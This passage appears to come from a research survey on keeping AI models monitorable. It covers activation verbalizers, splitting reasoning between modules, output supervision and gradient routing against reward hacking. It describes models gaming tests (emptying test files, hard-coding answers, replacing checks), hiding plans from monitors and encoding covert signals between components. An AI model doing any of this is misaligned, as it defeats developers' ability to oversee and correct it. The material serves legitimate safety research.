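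The researchers also tested the descriptions by editing them. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd one. The model always complied without the formula, but with it the model almost always gave an even number. It never mentioned the reward, though the NLA's descriptions did. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers carried a penalty, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it did after a random change of the same kind, which is good evidence that the description captured something that influenced the answer. Such edits are not always reliable, however. In a similar experiment, about half the attempts to change the rhyme in a poem worked.

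NLAs also did better than SAEs in the search for the hidden objective. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that automated auditors without access to the training data found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA, compared with under 3% without one. Success also depended on which layer the NLA was trained on. One trained two-thirds of the way through the network named individual biases but not the motive. And because the verbalizer began as a copy of the model under investigation, it had also absorbed the fictional Oxford study, so a clue could have come from its own memory rather than from the activations. That may not matter to an auditor, but it matters to someone who wants to know what the model was computing when it gave a particular answer.

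The descriptions contain many errors. The Decoder reports that claims about the general topic of a text were right about 64% of the time, while specific details such as quotations and numbers were right only 24% of the time. Anthropic's researchers trust themes more when they recur across neighbouring tokens, and check important findings by other means. In one case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492, and Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand. An analysis of SAE-type features supported this, since a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the problem.

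Claims about a text are easy to check against the text, but there is no such record of what a model was computing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the main criticism, that a description can be specific enough to pick out the right activations and still explain them poorly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early result from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Its descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better.

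Tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues address part of this criticism. Reconstruction worsened only slightly when they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, so the descriptions probably do not rely on a hidden code. But deleting a false claim harmed reconstruction more when the claim was related to the text. The reward can therefore encourage false statements that are close to the subject, such as naming the wrong king from the right dynasty. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes a different training method to reduce such errors.

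A verbalizer's description might also come from the surrounding text, which the activations partly preserve, rather than from the model's own processing. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing NLAs to twelve lightly retrained models, each of which would hint at a secret word but never say it. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of token positions, although the hints could have given some of these answers away. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the retrained model's before producing a description. This should cancel much of what both models take from the text, and the method still recovered the secret word for most of the models. A developer could make the same comparison before and after reinforcement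 learning, but a reward hack may be much harder to put into words than a single secret noun.

An NLA generates hundreds of tokens for each activation, so Anthropic considers it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript or to use for large-scale monitoring during training. SAE features and linear probes require much less compute.

### Using internal signals as rewards

A developer who has found a feature for cheating might want to include it in the reward. With $\lambda$ now standing for the size of the penalty, the reward would be

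$$R = R_{\text{tests}} - \lambda f_j.$$

Searching a model's activations for a shortcut is reasonable because they might distinguish an honest fix from a copied one, which tests cannot do. Activations may also be harder to fake than written reasoning. A model can write about counters and builds while it deletes a test's contents, but some part of the network has to compute that edit.

The argument against this penalty is that it applies to one direction, as measured by one SAE. Training can lower $f_j$ by making the model stop cheating, or by moving the relevant information to other directions, to another layer or to the part of the activations that the SAE does not explain. The reward is the same in each case, but in all except the first, the detector no longer works. For this reason, thezvi's rule against training on a detection signal covers internal signals as well as written thoughts.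 Shiromani and colleagues likewise warn that developers could misuse their metric to train models to hide unfaithfulness better without becoming more truthful.

Removing a feature after training puts much less pressure on the model to hide anything, because the edit does not reward the model for a low reading. Marks and colleagues retrained only the classifier after their edit and kept the language model fixed, so the model could not rebuild its representation of gender elsewhere. Training the whole network on the biased labels would have rewarded it for doing so. Similarly, a coding agent could rebuild its cheating feature if it is trained again with a faulty reward after someone has removed that feature.

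A developer can also use an internal signal to find and fix the cause of a problem. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and NLA descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a Russian speaker. This led Anthropic to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. Correcting such examples removes the cause of the behaviour without penalising the activations that revealed it.

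Supporters and critics of internal rewards disagree mainly about how easily training can make a shortcut undetectable. Experiments could test this. For example, a researcher could repeat OpenAI's test on its coding agent, penalizing a cheating feature instead of written thoughts, and check whether cheating fell along with the feature's value.

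## Splitting the reasoning between separate models or programs

A developer can build a system from separate parts and let one part pass information to the next only as text that a person can read. If the second part never receives the question, everything it learns about the question has to be in that text. This is an alternative to searching a finished network for a shortcut, which requires the developer to work out how the network stores the shortcut.

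If $q$ is the question, $m$ the text that passes between the parts and $a$ the answer, the design aims for

$$P(a \mid q, m) = P(a \mid m).$$

This means once the text is fixed, changing the question cannot change the chance of any answer. An ordinary chain of thought does not meet this condition, because the model can still read the question, including any hint in it, while it writes the answer. The condition does not limit how the first part chooses the text.

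### One model picks the facts and another draws the conclusion

*Selection-Inference*, a 2022 paper by Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins at DeepMind, splits each step of reasoning between two modules. The selection module reads the question and a list of facts and picks a few of the facts. The inference module receives only those facts and writes one new fact that follows from them. The new fact joins the list, the cycle repeats a fixed number of times, and the last inference is the answer. Both modules use the same language model, which has 7 billion weights, but with different examples in the prompt.

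One question asked for the colour of Greg, who is a lion. The selection module picked "Brian is a lion" and "Brian is white", and the inference module concluded that lions are often white. In the next step it combined this rule with the fact that Greg is a lion and concluded that Greg is white. A reader can see from these steps that the answer is based on only one other lion.

The selection module often made up facts when it could write freely. The researchers therefore used the model to score how probable each listed fact was as the next selection, and copied the most probable one.

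On ten logic tasks, this system got 58.75% of answers right, compared with 41.32% for the same model using a chain of thought and 2.94% for that model answering directly. A model forty times larger got 44.03% with a chain of thought. Comparing the system with the 2.94% score exaggerates its benefit, because the model answering directly had to produce the exact wording of the answer. When the small model chose from a list of options, it got 57.31% without any written reasoning, though that test is easier because a guess can be right.

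Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, extended the design and trained a separate model for each job. Their selection model writes only labels such as "sent 3", and a program replaces each label with the sentence it stands for. A third model, the halter, judges whether the latest inference is enough to answer the question. If so, it picks the answer option that best matches the inference. If the system reaches a set number of steps without an answer, it returns "Unknown".

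To test whether the answers depended on the reasoning, the researchers took away the information needed to solve the problems. For science questions, they swapped in facts from an unrelated problem. For true-or-false logic problems, they kept the rules and removed the facts. They compared the split system with a single model that wrote a proof and then an answer:

| Share of questions answered correctly | Split system | Single model |
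|---|---|---|
| Science, right facts | 72.4% | 64.6% |
| Science, facts from another problem | 9.4% | 30.0% |
| Logic, complete information | 78.3% | 65.4% |
| Logic, facts removed | 29.5% | 61.2% |

On the logic problems, removing the facts lowered the single model's score by only about four points, so its answers can't have depended much on its proofs. The split system scored below the 50% expected from guessing because it answered "Unknown" in 69.7% of cases, which was the right response with the facts missing. This is good evidence that the split design blocked a shortcut that the single model was using.

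Blocking made-up facts slightly lowered accuracy on some questions. When the list included irrelevant facts, the split system with search got 72.9% of science questions right, compared with 76.2% for a model that wrote its whole proof in one go, with the same halter and a search for the best proof. But the one-go model made up facts in 40% of those problems, while the split system did so in almost none.

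The selection model still reads the question, so it can still take a shortcut. Suppose the list mentions a white lion and a green lion, and a remark in the prompt hints that Greg is green. The selection model could pick the green lion, and the inference model would then correctly infer from that fact that Greg is green. The written trace would show which lion the answer was based on but not why the model chose it. Creswell and colleagues consider it a benefit that a reader can see the choice and decide whether to trust it. Checking the choice is feasible with a dozen facts but would be much harder with thousands. The method also needs someone to supply the relevant facts, which Creswell and Shanahan consider unlikely in most real settings.

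### A program that a solver runs

The second part can be ordinary software instead of a neural network. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) had a language model translate each question into a program with comments in plain English. Software such as a Python interpreter then ran the program to get the answer. In one example, Gabrielle has a daughter, Dorothy, who has a son, Vincent. The model wrote down the two relationships, and a small rule engine combined "daughter" and "son" into "grandson".

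The researchers used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, and compared the method with an ordinary chain of thought:

| Task | Chain of thought | Program and solver |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 63.3% | 72.3% |
| Working out dates | 59.9% | 81.6% |
| Family relationships | 48.5% | 58.9% |
| Plans for a kitchen robot | 86.4% | 89.3% |
| General knowledge in several steps (StrategyQA) | 72.5% | 63.0% |

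Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 50.8 points when the model had to work out the result of its own program, so much of the method's accuracy depended on the solver. Current models would gain less from a solver here, since they make far fewer arithmetic errors of this kind. The method did worse on StrategyQA, partly because Codex had seen little of the logic language it had to write, and 29% of the errors there were syntax errors. Many StrategyQA questions also require factual knowledge, which a solver cannot supply.

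The solver guarantees that the answer comes from the program, but not that the program correctly represents the question. *Logic-LM*, a similar system also from 2023, describes its reasoning as faithful as long as the model has formulated the problem correctly. Lyu and colleagues call the translation stage opaque because the method doesn't explain how the model got from the question to the program.

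In the bookshelf problem, a solver that ran 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 would return 96, so the model could not have claimed that the product was 48. But the model could write a program that consists of `answer = 48` under several lines of comments about which books must stand together. The solver would return 48, and the program would be a faithful account of where the number came from. Someone who read only the comments would not notice that the answer was hard-coded, though the code makes this obvious. In their main experiments, Lyu and colleagues did not require the comments to match the code.

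They also asked people to check programs that had produced correct answers. For most types of task, the reviewers judged more than 90% of the programs fully correct, but on StrategyQA only 66.7%. StrategyQA questions have only two possible answers, so a flawed program often gets the right one by luck. For example, when asked whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, the model correctly answered "True", although one of its steps stated that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. Some of the reviewers' complaints were mistaken, including all of those about family relationships.

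*Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025) describes a later version of the solver design that can use four kinds of solver, including one for if-then rules and one for sets of constraints. The system pairs each formal line with the English sentence it translates, so a reader can check the translation line by line. This would help against one simple error or cheat, in which the translator lists the statement to be proved among the known facts and the solver then confirms it.

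*Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) uses a solver that checks whether logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true together. The paper acknowledges that language models make translation errors and that some questions have no single answer. When strict logic fails, the system relaxes it and looks for the step where the reasoning failed. This makes the system more useful on untidy questions but weakens the guarantee that strict logic provides.

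In *SymbolLKG* (2026), the model represents the problem as a graph of entities and constraints, then turns the graph into code. If the code fails, the model sees the error message and tries again until the code runs or time runs out. The paper claims that the output is a rigorous proof or a logically valid assignment, but this holds only for the problem as written in the code. An error message can show that a line is malformed, but not that a constraint is missing or that the model has typed the answer directly into the code. Rewarding the model whenever its code runs would create the same problem as rewarding it for any Lean proof that compiles.

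### Subquestions in separate contexts

Many questions are hard to translate into code. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) kept everything in English and limited what the model could see at each step. In their main method, factored decomposition, the model breaks the question into simpler ones, answers each in a fresh context that contains only that simpler question, and then combines the results.

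To decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, for example, the model generates questions about when each band formed. The answers are 1996 and 2004, so it concludes "yes". If a user had remarked that the answer was probably "no", the calls that looked up the dates would not have included the remark.

The researchers, nearly all at Anthropic, tested a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3 on 1,200 questions from four sets. They compared factored decomposition with an ordinary chain of thought and with a version in which the model wrote and answered the subquestions in a single context. To measure faithfulness, they cut the reasoning short or planted mistakes in it, much as Lanham's team had. They also ran a test in which the user suggested a wrong answer.

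| | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that differ when the reasoning stops early (average over cuts) | 10.8% | 11.7% | 20.5% |
| Answers that change after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

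The last row is the most relevant to cheating, because the reasoning never mentioned the suggestion. Keeping the suggestion away from the calls that answered the subquestions protected accuracy. Writing in subquestions did not help by itself, and the single-context version lost even more accuracy than the chain of thought. In a milder test, where every worked example in the prompt had the answer A, the three methods hardly differed.

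A loss of 9.2 points is still substantial. The final call receives the original question along with the subanswers, so it can ignore any that do not fit the suggestion. The model also chooses the subquestions, and could choose ones that favour a particular answer.

Using separate contexts lowered accuracy by about four points. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that made no sense without the original question, failed to get an answer, and asked it again unchanged. A system that depends more on its written steps will also follow wrong ones. All the results come from one model on short multiple-choice questions, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues were unsure whether training the model for this kind of work would remove the loss of accuracy.

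### One model reasons and another writes the answer

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and others suggested dividing a reasoning model into a reasoner, which writes the chain of thought, and a writer, which turns it into an answer. They nicknamed the reasoner the "shoggoth", after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, and the writer the "face". Selection, translation and decomposition all restrict what a model can use, but this proposal leaves the reasoning unrestricted and tries to protect it from the pressure that led OpenAI's coding agent to hide its plans.

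Training would reward both the reasoner and the writer for getting the task right, but only the writer for tone, tact and appearance. If a good answer must not mention some embarrassing consideration, the writer can learn to leave it out, and the reasoner doesn't need to. A monitor would read the reasoner's text.

The proposal also includes an optional third model, a paraphraser, which rewords the reasoning before the writer receives it. Like the paraphrase tests on earlier models, this would destroy any private code in the wording. Because the rewording would happen during training, the writer could never use such a code, so one would be less likely to form. The paraphraser cannot restore anything the reasoner left out, and careless rewording could damage a formula or a line of code.

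One suggested extension would repeat the split at every step of a long task. The model would think privately and then show a grader a single step, which training would reward without regard to later steps. The model would therefore gain nothing by using one step to set up a later cheat, and a monitor could check the private text for attempts to fool the grader within a step.

The value of seeing a model's bad reasoning depends on what the company does about it. Abram Demski saw little benefit in leaving the chain of thought free of safety training, because large AI companies have a strong financial incentive to do little about what they find. He said this with very low confidence and has since pointed readers to an updated view that came out of talks with Kokotajlo. Giving outsiders access to the reasoning would partly address his objection, which is more about the companies than the method.

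### How a reward for the output reaches the reasoning

The proposal assumes that a single model is not safe even when graders see only its answers. Drori and colleagues tested this in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (November 2025). They trained models against a monitor that was shown only the output, and found that the reasoning could still become less revealing.

The usual formula for reinforcement learning shows the two ways in which this can happen. Let $x$ be the task, $c$ the chain of thought, $y$ the output and $R(y)$ a reward that depends on the output alone. If $\pi$ stands for the probabilities the model gives to its own text, training moves the weights in the direction

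$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(c \mid x) \;+\; R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x, c)\big].$$

The first term makes a chain of thought more probable when the output that follows it earns a high reward. Suppose the leap-year agent always passes its emptied test and earns 1, but loses 0.5 if its closing message mentions the edit. The message mentions the edit 80% of the time when the reasoning states the plan openly, and 20% of the time when the reasoning is vague. Open reasoning then earns 0.6 on average and vague reasoning earns 0.9, so training favours vague reasoning even though no grader reads the reasoning.

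The second term applies only to the output, but the same weights also generate the chain of thought. Training for harmless-looking answers may therefore also produce harmless-looking thoughts, which Greenblatt suspects has happened in Claude models.

Drori and colleagues tried a remedy for each effect. They addressed the shared weights with Kokotajlo's division, using one model to write the reasoning and another to write the output. They addressed the first effect by applying the penalty for bad-looking output only to the output tokens, while the reward for doing the task still reached both parts. In the example, open and vague reasoning would then each earn 1, so training would not favor either. The remedies gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training did.

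This seems to conflict with the results of Xiong and colleagues, whose small models mostly became easier to monitor when the reward depended only on the output. But they rewarded correct answers in the right format, whereas a penalty on how an answer looks can also make the reasoning look better. Developers of commercial models use both kinds of reward, so they cannot assume that hiding the reasoning from graders is enough to keep it monitorable.

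The remedies leave the reward for the task itself in place, and the reasoner needs that reward to improve. If the reward is faulty, the reasoner can learn to exploit it without any mention of this in what it writes, as happened with Yan and Hewitt's models. A second model also doesn't prevent ordinary engineering mistakes like the one that sent Claude's reasoning to Anthropic's reward code. Redwood Research expects such failures to become more dangerous with more powerful systems, as a limited number of people oversee a growing amount of work done by AI.

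### What would change if the parts trained together

The early systems that split up the reasoning had little opportunity to learn to cheat. Creswell and Shanahan trained each model separately and never rewarded the system for its final answers. Lyu's and Radhakrishnan's teams only wrote prompts for existing models. Their results therefore show how well a split works before anyone has trained the system in a way that could reward cheating.

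Training the whole system on an outcome reward would reward the first part for sending whatever makes the second part produce the rewarded answer. The first part could send a code even if it can only choose between fixed sentences. There are 190 ways to pick two facts from a list of 20, so the choice can convey about 7.6 bits, and naming one of four options takes only 2. A selection model could learn to send a certain pair of facts to mean "C", and an inference model trained alongside it could learn to decode the pair. Each sentence would still be true and legible, but the text would no longer explain the answer. Keeping the inference model fixed, or training it separately, would make such a code much harder to establish.

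Each part is also a neural network that learned facts of its own in training. An inference model might ignore an unusual fact and write what it learned instead, for instance that sheep are afraid of wolves, even when the facts it was given contradict this. Creswell and colleagues suspected that the larger model in their comparison did this. It did worse than the small one when both chose from lists of options. Splitting the reasoning does not prevent such an error, but a reader can catch it by checking the inference against the selected facts.

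This approach can require considerable computation. On five-step logic problems, Creswell and Shanahan's system got 38.4% right without a search and 63.4% with one. The search tries several next steps for each partial chain and keeps the best chains. If it keeps five chains and tries five continuations of each, a five-step problem takes 105 trial steps instead of 5, and each trial step requires a selection, an inference and a score.

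A coding agent would be harder to divide than these question-answering systems. A developer could have one model read the bug report and the project and write a plan, then have a second model edit the date function from the plan alone. If the second model has no access to the test file, it cannot empty the test. But the first model has to explore the project to write a useful plan, and if it finds a copy of the finished fix, it can present that fix as its own design.

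## Networks built so that their parts can be read or removed

Splitting a system between separate models controls what passes from one to the next, but each model is still an ordinary network, and a shortcut could be anywhere inside it. In a standard transformer, each training example can adjust nearly all the weights, so the same weights end up serving many unrelated purposes. A developer can't delete a habit such as emptying test files, because probably no group of weights produces that habit and nothing else. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to take such a network apart after training. Other methods change the training or the design so that the network develops parts that a person can read or remove.

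### Why a mixture of experts is not modular enough

Many large models already look modular. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several smaller networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), which describes an early open model of this kind, reports no obvious division of experts by topic. The router sent biology abstracts, philosophy papers and papers written in LaTeX to almost the same mix of experts, though it always sent the indentation in code to the same ones. If one expert had handled medicine and another mathematics, as the name suggests, one might also have handled cheating.

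In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) measured how varied each expert's subjects are. For each expert in two open models, they found the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They then sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 features in one group, and random sorting would spread them over about 17. On average, an expert's features fell into 10.8 groups in one model and 11.3 in the other.

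Two things may explain why the experts don't each specialise in one topic. Unrelated topics rarely occur together, so they can share an expert without interfering. Training also usually penalises uneven use of the experts, so when a batch of text covers only a few topics, the router has to spread each topic across many experts.

Other researchers find clearer patterns in what experts do. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes experts as specialized for small operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13% to 23% of experts held 66% to 83% of the neurons specific to a given domain. But those experts served other domains too, so deleting one would damage several abilities and probably leave part of the targeted ability in other experts.

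Experts can be trained to match human categories if someone supplies the categories. In the small models in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), each task went mainly to one expert only when the training objective included task labels. Accuracy was about the same with or without the labels.

### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) uses labels to decide where in a network learning takes place. The developer labels some of the data expected to teach the unwanted behaviour and reserves a region of the network for it. The labelled data change only that region during training, and the developer deletes the region afterwards.

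The gradient tells a training algorithm which way to move each weight to reduce the loss, $L$. In its simplest form, the method multiplies the gradient by a mask:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, m \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}.$$

Here $\theta$ is a weight and $\eta$ is the step size. For labelled data, the mask $m$ is 1 inside the reserved region and 0 outside it. For other data, $m$ is 1 everywhere. The whole network still computes the output, and the mask affects only which weights are updated afterwards.

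An invented network with two weights shows why this can work even when many labels are missing. Its tendency to cheat is $r + f$, where $f$ is in the reserved region and $r$ is not. Both weights start at 0. A labelled example of cheating changes only $f$, while an unlabelled one changes both weights, and each change is a small fraction of the remaining gap, $1 - r - f$. If half of the examples are labelled, $f$ changes twice as often as $r$, so training ends with $f = 2/3$ and $r = 1/3$. Deleting $f$ then removes two-thirds of the tendency. If the developer had instead discarded the labelled examples and trained an ordinary network on the rest, it would still have learned to cheat completely.

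Once the reserved region has learned something from labelled data, it also helps with similar unlabelled data, leaving the rest of the network less to learn. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In one of their language models, they routed only the word "California" to a single number in the activations. That number also became associated with Oregon, Sacramento and Los Angeles.

The simplest real demonstration of the method used a small network that compressed pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuilt the pictures from them. Training routed the digits 0–4 to one half of the numbers and 5–9 to the other. A separate decoder given only the second half could rebuild 5–9, but for 0–4 it produced nearly the same blur every time.

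A game on a five-by-five grid was a closer parallel to cheating. The agent earned a reward for reaching either a diamond or a ghost, but the researchers wanted it to reach only diamonds. They could tell which one it reached in only some games, and the agent could see which squares they were watching. When they penalised the ghosts they saw, the agent learned to avoid watched ghosts and walk to unwatched ones. They then used gradient routing to train a separate module for each target, and switched off the ghost module. With only 5% of squares checked, this worked about as well as other methods did with six times as much checking. But the network had only 273,000 weights, and the remaining module had to be able to play by itself.

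### Removing biology from a language model

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version for language models and used it to remove knowledge of biology. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, using the labels of Wikipedia's own topic classifier. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 64 of 4,096 neurons. They treated the articles in three ways:

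| Articles | While the model computes its output | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | The whole network is active | Reserved region only |
| Most of the others | The whole network is active | All |
| A random tenth of the others | The reserved region is switched off | Everything else |

The last group trains the network to work without the region that will be deleted. After the deletion, the model was worse at predicting biology text than models of equal general ability trained without the biology articles. One likely reason is that filtering out whole articles leaves in the biology contained in articles on medicine or chemistry.

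The model needed about 5% or 6% more computation to match the general ability of an ordinary one. When the researchers retrained it on biology, it took 350 steps to reach the ordinary model's level in the subject, as many as a model whose training data had excluded biology and all the neighbouring subjects. A model that had learned biology and then undergone a standard unlearning method took 50. The knowledge was therefore mostly gone, not just suppressed.

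In a separate experiment with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left 20% of the Spanish (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted part of the model, the rest handled Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so about 0.7% of the unlabelled material had leaked into the part they kept. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights. This trend is encouraging, but the models were tiny and the researchers did not test a mixture-of-experts design.

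In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 5 billion weights with removable modules for subjects such as virology and cybersecurity, so that a developer could offer some users more abilities than others. Removing a module worked nearly as well as never training on the subject. They labeled documents mostly by source, which is easy for virology papers. Reward hacking can't be labeled by source, because the model produces the cheating attempts itself during training.

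### Confining reward hacking to a removable part

In October 2026 Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied the idea to reward hacking, with a monitor's verdicts as the labels. Their method, GRAFT, freezes an existing model and adds two sets of new neurons, one to keep and one to delete. If the monitor flags an attempt, the attempt changes only the neurons to delete, with double strength. An unflagged attempt changes both sets. The model also practises on other tasks with the neurons to delete switched off. Apart from scaling, the two updates are

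$$g_{\text{keep}} = g_{\text{unflagged}} + g_{\text{practice}}, \qquad g_{\text{delete}} = g_{\text{unflagged}} + 2\,g_{\text{flagged}}.$$

Attempts that the monitor flags keep their full reward, so the model gains nothing during training by fooling it. This removes the incentive that led OpenAI's coding agent to hide its plans.

The main test used Qwen3-8B on a number puzzle. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once, and return both its solution and the program that checked it. It could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passed, by removing the rule against reusing numbers, or by changing the puzzle. The monitor caught only the first method.

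Without any intervention, the model learned to replace the check in most attempts. When the researchers penalised flagged attempts, it stopped replacing the check but removed the rule about reusing numbers in about 26% of attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor might have concluded that the cheating had stopped. GRAFT reduced all cheating to nearly zero after deletion, and the share of puzzles the model solved honestly was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. The routing mattered, because the model still cheated about 22% of the time when the researchers ignored the monitor, let every attempt change both sets of neurons and then deleted one set.

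This result is weaker evidence of a defence against unseen cheats than it sounds. Under GRAFT the model never took up the kinds of cheating that the monitor missed, probably because the detectable kind still earned full reward and switching would have gained it nothing. There was therefore little undetected cheating to remove. Six toy tasks give better evidence. In one, a model with 135 million weights earned extra reward for padding answers about colour with words such as "actually" or "indeed", and the monitor did not recognise "indeed". The model used both kinds of word during training, and deletion suppressed both. But those words are near-synonyms. Emptying a test and copying a finished fix have much less in common, so one may not be absorbed along with the other.

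Ward and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded coding sessions, half of which contained cheating. Only a fifth of the cheating sessions had labels. When prompted to cheat, the finished model never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered sessions cheated on about 30% of tasks. Without that prompt, most methods produced little cheating and GRAFT had no clear advantage. They trained one model per method and tested it on 99 tasks.

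A developer who uses GRAFT needs a monitor that recognises at least one form of hacking, but doesn't need a list of every hack. The monitor's flags should also be mostly right, because a false alarm sends learning from honest work into the neurons that will be deleted. Without the practice tasks, performance on two of the six toy tasks fell almost to zero. For a related method in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the developer has to know more beforehand. During training, the method attaches extra weights that already carry the unwanted trait, so that the model has less need to learn it, and it removes those weights afterwards. Weights carrying an unrelated trait worked significantly worse, and random weights hardly helped.

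For the leap-year agent, a simple monitor could flag the emptied test, and GRAFT might confine the habit of emptying tests to the neurons to be deleted. It could confine copying too if the monitor had a record of which files the agent had opened. Whether it would remove a special case for one date depends on whether the network handles that as the same sort of behaviour, and nobody has tested this.

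Frontier developers are more likely to accept gradient routing than any other design here, because it can start from an existing model and needs little extra machinery. Their main objection would probably be its performance. Ward and colleagues say that GRAFT often does worse on the intended task than a simple penalty, partly because useful skills can end up in the deleted neurons. If the model cheats in every attempt during training, the other neurons have no honest attempts to learn from.

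### Networks with almost all connections removed

Gradient routing makes part of a network removable but not readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the whole network readable. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 stayed nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one idea over many neurons. Mixture-of-experts models are sparse in a different sense, since they use only a few experts at a time but nearly all the weights in each expert are nonzero.

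The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other neuron and channel frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the network depended on it.

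One circuit decides whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second signal from there to the end of the text, where it selects the matching mark.

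Attention takes a weighted average over the tokens. Suppose the opening mark gets a score of 5 and the other nine tokens get 0. The opening mark's weight is then $e^5/(e^5 + 9)$, or about 0.94. If the second signal is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one and 0 everywhere else, the head outputs +0.94 or −0.94, which is enough to determine the answer.

Researchers can also use a traced circuit to predict a model's mistakes. Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text. With two open brackets in ten tokens, the average is 0.2, and with one it is 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 would separate them. But two open brackets in 40 tokens average only 0.05, which is below the threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did. Such lists also caused mistakes in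 ordinary models of similar ability.

A person who could trace a shortcut this well might be able to say which inputs would trigger it. The shortcut might also have its own circuit, though one still connected to the rest of the network. The neurons and channels in the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The main channels of the bracket circuit have 283. The researchers took about a day to interpret each of three circuits by hand, and they needed a task that isolated the behaviour, so someone would have to suspect a shortcut before looking for its circuit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the weights left in these sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. That could eventually let researchers search for shortcuts they don't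 already suspect.

Frontier developers would not accept the computation that sparse models need, which is 100 to 1,000 times that of an ordinary model of equal ability, both in training and in use. At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser also makes the model less capable. Gao and colleagues say such models are unlikely ever to reach frontier ability. They suggest training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with translators between their activations, and restricting the sparse model to a narrow subject such as deception. In early tests, changing the "type of quotation mark" signal in a sparse model also changed which quotation mark the ordinary model produced. Nobody has yet reported doing this for a reward hack.

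### Predictions that pass through named concepts

A concept-bottleneck model makes its predictions from an internal layer in which each entry stands for a named concept. A person can read which concepts are active and turn one down. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, built such models for classifying and generating text. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) describes versions with up to 3 billion weights and over 700 concepts. According to that paper, their main drawback is that they need training data annotated with those concepts.

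The largest attempt is an 8-billion-weight model that the company Guide Labs released in February 2026, and the results described here are the company's own claims about its product. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) claims that the model can trace any token it writes back to the prompt, to human-understandable concepts and to its training data. The company reports that the model trained on 1.35 trillion tokens and performs "within range" of models trained on two to seven times as much data. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) claims that capability and interpretability improved together as the company increased training compute a thousandfold. The technical report of the same title gives the number of concepts as over 100,000.

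Even 100,000 concepts do not cover everything a model needs to write good text. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a strict bottleneck can discard useful information and so lower accuracy. One remedy is to add a path without names. *Steerling-8B Demo*, a web demonstration of Guide Labs' model, describes its internal states as a combination of known and unknown concepts. In simplified form, the score for a possible next token $t$ is then

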